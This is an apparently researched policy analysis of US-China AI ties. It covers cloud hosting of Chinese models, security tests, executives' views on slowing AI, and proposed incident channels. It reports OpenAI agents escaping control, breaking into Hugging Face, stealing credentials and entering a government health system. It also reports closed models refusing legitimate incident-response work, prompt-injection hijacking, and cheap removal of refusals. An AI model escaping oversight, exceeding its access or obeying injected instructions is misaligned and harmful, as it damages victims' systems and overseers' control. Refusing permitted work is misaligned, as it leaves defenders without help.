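Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud in January 2025. By June 2026, Microsoft was testing DeepSeek's V4 for Copilot Cowork, one of its office products, according to The Cryptonomist's *Microsoft’s AI business in China is built on a $1B contradiction* (2026). Amazon has offered DeepSeek and Qwen models through its cloud since 2025.

In the other direction, ByteDance is Microsoft's largest Chinese customer for OpenAI's models and was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. According to Particle.news' *Microsoft Sells OpenAI Models to Major Chinese Tech Firms Through Azure*, Microsoft takes precautions: it runs the models in data centres outside China, such as in Singapore, sells only to established companies and uses automated monitoring to look for misuse. OpenAI has privately told Microsoft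 that it worries about customers copying its models.

As a paying customer, ByteDance can at least report a fault in a GPT model to Microsoft, a channel that is not open to a Chinese safety researcher whom OpenAI has barred.

### What a cloud provider does before offering a Chinese model

Microsoft's preparation of R1 is the best-documented example:

1. **Scanning the files.** Microsoft checks prominent models for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. A scan can find malicious code in a file, but it is much less likely to find bad behaviour that the model learned in training.
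2. **Testing behaviour.** Microsoft (2025) described red-teaming R1 and running automated tests of how it behaved.
3. **Reviewing security.** Staff look for weaknesses in the model and the system around it.
4. **Isolating the model.** It runs on Microsoft's servers with no connection to the developer, so DeepSeek never sees customers' questions.
5. **Adding a filter.** A separate program checks for harmful content.
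6. **Setting terms.** Customers have to follow the developer's licence and Microsoft's own conditions.

Most Chinese models probably get less attention than R1 did. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, examined the security risks of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2026, he found in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) that Microsoft's announcement about R1 was the only time a major cloud provider had claimed to have rigorously tested a Chinese model. Amazon and Google had never publicly claimed to have tested one, though they may have tested some privately.

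Microsoft has since narrowed its claim. Its documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which Remler wrote for Just Security in August. This leaves safety evaluation to customers, many of whom presumably know less about testing models than Microsoft does.

### Why the findings don't seem to reach the developer

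If Microsoft's testers found a new way to bypass R1's refusals, DeepSeek would be the obvious company to tell. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft shares such findings with DeepSeek, and there are several likely reasons.

The user often has no relationship with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A user can also deal with many faults itself by adding a filter or retraining its copy. Waiting for the developer's fix would take longer, and the user would then have to download and test a new version.

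There are legal and political risks too. The Entity List restricts what an American company may send Z.ai. In April 2026 the House committees also asked Airbnb and Anysphere for their communications with Chinese model providers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). An engineer who emails Alibaba about a weakness in Qwen now has to consider how a congressional investigator would interpret the email.

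These ties therefore give Chinese developers a weaker commercial reason to fix faults than one might expect. Alibaba gains prestige when Airbnb uses Qwen, but it wouldn't lose any payments if Airbnb stopped.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 could change this. Any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. A large American cloud provider could use such an agreement to set up a contact for reporting faults and to require Moonshot to fix them promptly. But the provider would also have to accept Moonshot's terms, which its customers might never see.

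Published tests already seem to influence Chinese developers. Remler reported that when several companies moved to reasoning models, their models refused far fewer harmful biology questions. Tencent's Hunyuan went from refusing 98 per cent to 6 per cent, and ByteDance's Doubao from 96 to 7. The rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem, which Remler took as a sign that the companies add safety measures to match published scores. Even if that is the motive, outside testers found a serious fault and the developers responded without any private contact.

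### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious data set, stole login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team needed AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

When Hugging Face analysed a security incident, the closed models it tried first refused to help because the work meant submitting real attack commands. Their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

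Chief executive Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council about the case on 23 September. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said, meaning the gap between attackers and defenders, and between the few companies and countries that have the technology and everyone else. He argued that the world needed open-source AI to defend itself and called for stronger global standards on disclosing incidents, including a duty to share full records of what the agents did, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026).

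Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue had a commercial interest in this argument. His company was more cautious in its disclosure, writing that the experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models and that it was sending feedback to the providers that had blocked it. The disclosure contains no mention of feedback to Z.ai, whose model had worked.

The case is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but the model doesn't have to be Chinese. American developers could also relax their safeguards for security teams they have vetted. That would solve the refusals, though a company would still have to send its stolen credentials to someone else's servers.

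Days after the disclosure, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

### The security case against Chinese models

Remler relied heavily on tests by CAISI, which found that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and gave away login details. In other prompt injection tests, nearly 77 per cent of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek's R1, compared with 27 per cent against OpenAI's o1-preview.

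These weaknesses remain when an American company hosts the model. However, the figures are getting old, since R1 dates from January 2025, and they cover DeepSeek, while Airbnb uses Qwen and Cursor uses Kimi. The damage also depends on what the hijacked agent can do. A programming agent may be able to change a company's software, but a model that only summarises support calls can't email anyone.

CAISI also asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how often their answers repeated the Communist Party's talking points:

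| Model | Share of party talking points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.4 to 3.6 per cent |
| DeepSeek R1, in Chinese | 9.3 per cent |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, in Chinese | 25.7 per cent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | About 25 per cent |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | About 14 per cent |

CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the bias was in the weights, not in a Chinese app's filter. DeepSeek's V3 still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre when researchers used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

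Remler concluded that each new generation of Chinese models was more aligned with the party. The numbers support this for DeepSeek, whose score nearly tripled in four months, but they include only one model each from Moonshot and Alibaba. The bias matters a lot in a search engine or a school, but much less in answers about a holiday booking. It may also affect code. CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

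Delangue has defended local hosting. He told an American interviewer that Hugging Face had used a version of GLM-5.2 adapted by Nvidia, and that a Chinese-origin model was completely safe to use in the United States, according to Chinese state broadcaster 国际在线's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026). The House committees partly agreed, finding that running the models in the United States greatly reduced the risk of sending user data to China.

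Local hosting protects the user's data but does not correct the model's behaviour, so "completely safe" is too strong. Remler also worried about dependence. Large organisations that build their systems around a Chinese model may find it hard to switch, and code that a start-up writes today may later reach a defence contractor.

The committees were also concerned about the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Bot Mutiny reported that modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. American open-weight models have the same general weakness.

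### Bans and bills in 2026

Some US government departments ban Chinese models, but private companies may use them. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). In November the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

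The House committees went further and recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start.

Remler argued in Just Security that a rushed ban would fail because companies have already downloaded the weights. He wanted Washington to test the models first, then restrict particular developers or uses based on the evidence. His June proposals included guidelines under which cloud providers would publish their test results before hosting a model from a foreign adversary, to help customers compare providers. DeepSeek or Moonshot could also use the results to fix faults in their models without an American engineer having to contact them.

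## What do company leaders say about cooperating?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the US government to seek a deal with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and neither government wanted a slower pace. Huawei's rotating chairman gave the clearest answer from a Chinese company, saying that Chinese developers should speed up. Some other Chinese company leaders have acknowledged severe risks, but they have little freedom to endorse a plan that their government has criticised.

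### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep chips from China long before he wanted to slow AI development. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the lead in AI, deny its adversaries advanced chips and later offer them a share of the benefits. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

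Amodei's view of slowing down changed later that year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

In the same essay, Amodei still asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark Shultz (2026) mocked in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. But he also told CBS that Washington and Beijing should at the very least agree not to use AI to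 develop biological weapons, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

The two positions can be compatible. Amodei wants chip controls to preserve the lead because a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. An agreement on biological weapons also needs less trust than most, since an engineered epidemic could easily spread back to the country that released it.

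China would have much less reason to accept the rest of the plan, which asks it to limit its pace while staying behind. Salib (2026) predicted in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would reject any pacing deal that left it permanently in second place.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questioned Amodei's premise that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei hadn't shown how a small advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and allies also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, why assume that the United States would still control it? This question is hard for Amodei because much of his essay is about developers losing control.

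### OpenAI

Sam Altman has shifted his emphasis more often. In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later he asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe.

By July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was writing in the *Washington Post* about a contest between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. In March 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled in a submission to the White House. The same document asked for relief from US state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, and the Chinese threat was a good argument for both requests. That May, Altman told a Senate committee that America's lead over China was probably not large.

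He appealed for a treaty just before Amodei's essay came out. On 11 September 2026, he told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached a deal on AI safety, Forlini reported. He later asked the US government to help bring about a coordinated slowdown.

The points Altman stressed usually suited OpenAI's needs at the time. In 2025 the company wanted looser rules in the US. In September 2026 it had to explain why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a shared limit would also have bound its rivals. Altman could still have believed everything he said, since a person can want both to lead in AI and to agree on shared rules.

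### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Hassabis has been more consistent. In interviews in 2025 he suggested an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with a separate inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2026 he supported a pause only if other developers stopped too. 字母榜's *阿莫迪口嗨AI减速，这边Opus 5.2疑似已灰测* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, counted him among the leaders who agreed in September that frontier AI might be moving too fast. It also noted that signs of new Google and Anthropic models appeared that same week. Google can probably afford a delay more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it still earns most of its money from advertising.

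Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024 that treating China as an enemy by default could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate in May 2025 that the winner of the AI race would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Both views suit Microsoft's business interests, since it sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance and wants governments everywhere to buy its cloud services.

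### Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Zuckerberg has long used competition with China as an argument against restrictions. In July 2024 he wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights, and that the United States should rely on open innovation. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. 字母榜 reported that in September 2026 he opposed any policy that slowed American releases, because it might give others the advantage.

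Meta is trying to catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a speed limit could keep it behind them. Chinese companies have much the same reason to distrust the proposal.

Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause. In a live online discussion that July, he told two members of Congress that China would be willing to work on international AI rules. He said he had warned officials in Beijing that a superintelligence could end up in charge of the country instead of the Communist Party. Few other American AI executives have made this argument to Chinese officials themselves.

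Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours of Amodei's essay, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). He had little to lose by agreeing. xAI trails the leaders and would gain time if they slowed down, and SpaceX, which Musk also runs, was receiving about $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic for computing power. xAI also received a failing grade for safety in the outside index published that July.

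Huang said at a Salesforce event on 15 September that the industry needed no new safety laws and that safety and speed did not conflict, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. At another conference, he said nobody in China talked about AI doom.

Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to speed up their work, and the export controls that Amodei defends shut it out of much of the Chinese market. *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, suggested that Nvidia might be the company most alarmed by a slowdown. Huang's claim about China was also wrong, at least as an absolute statement. CAICT's president had warned of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction at WAIC 2025, and Chinese company leaders have acknowledged that AI could threaten humanity.

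### The call of 12 September

The September debate began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because, he said, neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his post, which had drawn 172 million views.

Amodei published his essay four days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, which had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked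 computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The plan had three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives independent testers ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
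3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and take the problem of checking compliance seriously.

The steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but Chinese developers appear only in the third, where Amodei expects governments to negotiate. He did not propose that Anthropic contact DeepSeek directly. He also rejected a complete halt. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

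According to 字母榜, Amodei told CBS that he didn't know whether the international part was possible, because each country would worry that the other was slowing down in public while speeding up in secret.

Critics at home focused on his commercial interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that competition was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors.

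Amodei and Altman made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg reported that Amodei asked countries to start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and to develop ways of checking each other's promises before moving on to a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Roytburg observed that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few well-funded companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

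### How Washington and Beijing answered

Trump dismissed the idea almost at once. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he called Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said that weekend would stop American progress. Huang replied, "You're right," according to 字母榜's Chinese account. A day later, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

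China's foreign ministry also responded on 14 September, when its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global AI governance. He was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten US security. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presented the ministry's reply as a response to Amodei's call to curb Chinese AI. Officials might have reacted more mildly to an essay that asked only for a slower pace.

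The two governments rejected a slowdown but kept talking about safety. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said AI must always remain under human control.

Paul Triolo told Forlini before the summit that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. But Triolo thought an agreement was a long way off, because the two sides didn't yet agree on what governments should do, which models they should test, or how to test them.

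Chinese state media went further than the foreign ministry. Global Times quoted analysts who said the leading American companies wanted to turn a short-lived technical lead into permanent barriers. It also pointed out that Anthropic had kept signing huge contracts for computing power and that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Hu Xijin, the newspaper's former editor, was a little more generous to Amodei in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026). He accepted that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risk, but accused him of also trying to use a slowdown at the AI frontier to hold back Chinese AI. Hu thought Chinese models were as capable as the best American ones, or only three to six months behind.

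### Huawei's answer

A Chinese executive gave almost the opposite account three days after the foreign ministry spoke. At Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September, a reporter asked rotating chairman Xu Zhijun (Eric Xu) about the American calls to slow down. Xu said American developers had far more computing power, so perhaps only they knew how complex their models had become. He said Chinese developers needed to speed up until they could feel the risks themselves, and might then come to share the Americans' concern. He added that China had to balance developing AI with managing its risks. Huawei published the exchange on 5 October.

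*'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reported that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise that Chinese laboratories couldn't yet see the dangers that American ones described. The premise has some merit, because a company that has never watched its agents escape from a test will find it harder to imagine how that happens.

But it is a poor argument for going faster. A developer that learns about a danger only by reaching it has no time to prepare, and Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's accident without having one of their own. They may not have long to do so, because if Chinese models stay about half a year behind in hacking ability, one could match OpenAI's escaped agents early in 2027.

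Xu's company would benefit if Chinese developers followed his advice. Huawei makes AI chips but could not produce enough for its domestic customers. At the same event, its chip scientist Liao Heng predicted that six or seven Chinese laboratories would be training models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters within two years, according to a transcript on the news site ifeng. A slowdown would reduce demand for the machines Huawei is building for these laboratories.

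Xu was friendlier about relations between the two countries. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported him as saying that all business leaders wanted China and the United States to coexist peacefully and both governments to stay out of the market. He was arguing for trade, though, and contact on safety would probably need more help from governments than he seems to want.

### Other Chinese leaders

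Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, briefly discusses the risk of catastrophe in a video clip on Sina. He calls AI an amplifier of human civilisation and an enormous lever. Asked whether it could destroy civilisation, he replies that nobody can say the risk doesn't exist. Sina posted the clip on 29 November 2026, but the interview may be older, so it can't be assumed to be a reply to Amodei.

Most of the other statements also predate September 2026:

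| Leader | Occasion | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing, May 2023 | The greatest threat to humanity would be to stop innovating |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Laboratory | WAIC, July 2024 | Safety has fallen behind capability and the two should advance together |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, July 2024 | A lack of advanced chips, more than money, holds the company back |
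| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | WAIC, July 2025 | Human-level AI will arrive, and no single company will monopolise it |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Apsara conference, Hangzhou, September 2025 | Human-level AI is only a step towards superintelligence |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Public talks in 2025 | Rapid adoption matters more than having the strongest model |

Zhou has said the most about severe risk. He wants developers to stay close to the 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, where the two rise together, and he thinks most are well below it. A developer too far below the line should presumably slow its work on capability, so his idea has much in common with Amodei's. But Zhou runs a state-backed research institute, which doesn't have to compete with Alibaba for customers.

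Li's position is closest to the opposite extreme, though it dates from the first months of the ChatGPT boom. Wu's is the most striking because he announced that superintelligence was a company goal. Amodei and Altman have the same goal but regularly warn that it could end in disaster.

Liang seldom speaks in public. Chen Deli, one of his senior researchers, said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He said AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should warn the public. He was mainly concerned about jobs, which the American slowdown plan barely addresses.

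Z.ai's Zhang Peng is easier to judge by his company's actions than by his statements. Its safety record is patchy, but by signing the commitments in Seoul, it exposed itself to more foreign criticism than most of its Chinese competitors did.

Graylin and colleagues reported that the Chinese laboratories that treat safety as compliance already find the government's rules burdensome. They also found that the laboratories usually define artificial general intelligence as AI that is "smart enough to do human work". Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a capable employee will worry about it less than someone who expects a mind that nobody can control. This may explain part of the difference between laboratories in Hangzhou and San Francisco, but Wu's talk of superintelligence doesn't fit that explanation very well.

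The Chinese objection to slowing down had not weakened by December. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding research back. Gao also advises the government on AI strategy, so his remark is better evidence of official thinking than of what DeepSeek or Moonshot would do.

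### What the statements are worth as evidence

A statement is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's support for chip controls does Anthropic little harm, because the company already refuses Chinese customers and the controls hold back its Chinese rivals. His promise to let in outside evaluators is more convincing, because they may publish the failures they find.

The essay appeared the day after the press reported Anthropic's plan to raise up to $100 billion from a share sale, which made the timing look suspicious. A Chinese analyst told Global Times that a slowdown would let the company present weaker growth as responsible leadership. But talk of a slowdown would be an odd way to attract investors, who usually want faster growth.

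In September critics could fairly object that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. That changed with two measures that accompanied Amodei's second essay on 30 November. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

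Six weeks matter when the best open-weight model is about three months behind. The 14-day wait is less impressive, because Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors didn't seem to expect either measure to hurt the company much.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Chinese readers who thought in September that he wanted to keep China behind would have had little reason to change their minds after this November essay.

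Chinese statements are harder to interpret because the speakers are less free. Senior AI executives reportedly need permission to travel, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. After 14 September, a Chinese executive who praised Amodei's plan would have contradicted the foreign ministry and sided with someone who wanted to cut off the company's chip supply. Xu's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how Huawei would respond to a proposal without chip controls, and leaders who stayed out of the argument may have just been cautious.

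Even Yang's admission is weaker evidence than it sounds. Xi himself talks about keeping AI under human control, so a Chinese founder risks little by agreeing that the danger exists. Moonshot gave better evidence when it weakened Kimi's hacking skills, because that made the product less capable.

At WAIC 2026, people often told Graylin that AI diplomacy had no one like Henry Kissinger, with standing on both sides. Altman may come closest among the American executives. He has addressed Chinese researchers and was reportedly due to attend the state dinner for Xi at the September summit. But six days after the summit, OpenAI made its public accusation against people working for Moonshot.

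## Could the laboratories open a direct safety channel?

The laboratories could probably open a direct channel, at least for basic warnings, but no American developer has publicly announced one with a Chinese developer. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents. By mid-November they had not said who would staff it or which incidents would count, or announced any role for companies. Several researchers have proposed including companies. Some of the most useful steps, such as naming a safety contact, are small enough for a laboratory to take alone.

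### Private meetings

The best-known private talks took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts there to discuss AI risks, and that officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, not from the companies that train most Chinese models.

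People from industry also attended the closed workshop on crisis coordination in Shanghai in July 2025, but the list of companies is secret. Other contacts may well exist. A laboratory with a working contact on the other side would have good reason to keep it quiet while Congress and Chinese security officials are watching.

### The governments' alert channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Within a week, the US and Chinese governments confirmed they would set up a channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

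In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing methods as well as alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. China's public summary did not mention the work on testing.

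According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Trump gave no details.

The September statements describe a channel between two countries and don't mention companies. An American developer whose agents escaped would presumably tell a US agency, which would decide whether to alert Beijing. Before the talks, Washington had floated the more direct approach of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank considered self-policing far too weak after the summer's accidents. But such a request would at least have given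 company lawyers some official basis for approving a call to a laboratory in the other country.

### What an alert channel needs

The most detailed public advice comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), compared what an AI emergency would require with the existing lines between the two governments, and found four gaps:

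- **Speed.** The Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, needs 48 hours' notice before a call.
- **Expertise.** The people who answer existing lines may be unable to judge what an AI incident means.
- **Protocols.** The governments have no shared definitions or procedures for such incidents.
- **Resilience.** Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

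To close these gaps, Elmgren and Koh wanted a narrow, voluntary channel run by civilian agencies, which would keep it working by exchanging routine messages. Users would send technical facts and leave accusations to other forums. In the United States, the State Department could lead, with technical help from CAISI, which already deals with the main US developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration.

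They defined an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. That definition suits a line between governments, but it would exclude many accidents that matter to laboratories. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Such an event probably wouldn't justify alerting a minister urgently, but engineers at DeepSeek could learn from it.

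The government channel also depends on companies reporting their accidents at home first. Elmgren and Koh acknowledged that domestic reporting was underdeveloped in both countries but argued for starting work on the channel anyway because it takes time to set up.

### Proposals that include the companies

The same think tank later proposed a standing US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, modelled on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea (Godek and Elmgren, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, 2026). Participants would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set procedures for alerts and review incidents. Industry representatives would join technical officials in its subgroups.

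The Center for American Progress wanted an "AI red phone" between the governments and a regular working group that could include companies and independent safety organisations. It also wanted American officials to brief the Chinese side on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions. It suggested that Chinese leaders may be interested because they probably fear a rushed American model more than one from their own laboratories.

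| Proposal | Suggested by | Participants | Content | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident line | Elmgren and Koh | Civilian agencies | Technical facts about an incident | Urgent danger to life or property |
| Standing dialogue | Godek and Elmgren | Officials, industry, cybersecurity specialists | Definitions, routine information, reviews | Regular meetings and incidents |
| Exchange of test methods | Scott Singer of Carnegie | Governments, with advice from developers | How to organise red-teaming | Regular talks |
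| Joint tests of dangerous abilities | China, in terms the Center for American Progress wants to explore | Officials, scientists, companies, safety groups | Tests and possible limits | Working group meetings |
| Named contacts | Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University | Governments | Facts and intentions | The first stage of a crisis |
| Meetings in third countries | Xiao of Tsinghua University | Experts from both sides | Research and shared concerns | By arrangement |

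Lim and Kok reported that Sun recommended designated contacts and agreed incident categories for the government channel. Companies could easily copy the idea. Many software firms already publish a standard file on their websites that lists where outsiders can report security flaws. Anthropic or Moonshot could list a safety contact in the same way, without the other's agreement.

Mutual testing of public models could also start small. An American laboratory can already download Kimi and test it, so it could send Moonshot the results a few weeks before publishing them. Moonshot could test Claude in return only if Anthropic gave Moonshot's testers an account.

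A go-between could plausibly be based in Singapore, where researchers from leading American developers and Chinese institutions agreed on a list of priorities for safety research in 2025. An institute there could collect accident reports, remove the companies' names and circulate the lessons. NASA has done this for American aviation since 1976, so pilots can report mistakes without writing to the regulator that licenses them. However, a go-between would be too slow for an emergency, and using one wouldn't avoid export law, because sending technology to Singapore for delivery to China counts as exporting it to China.

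### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers a way to decide what to share. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel," each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus. Talks would help each side improve its safeguards and learn roughly what the other is doing, which matters because leaders who know nothing will assume the worst.

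A direct safety channel would require less trust than a treaty. If Chinese officials claim to test for a certain risk, the Americans can ask technical questions and judge from the answers whether anyone in the room has thought about the problem. A channel would also require less of governments than the agreements wanted by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by Brookings, which would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's.

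Sheehan's test would allow sharing a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less risk, and the effects compound, ten such techniques would cut the risk by about 94 per cent and raise capability by about 22 per cent.

Removing dangerous biology from training data easily passes this test. It makes a model less useful for building weapons, and researchers found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. An American laboratory could explain how it built and checked its filter. It should withhold the list of removed material, which an attacker could use as a reading guide, and let Alibaba's biologists write their own list.

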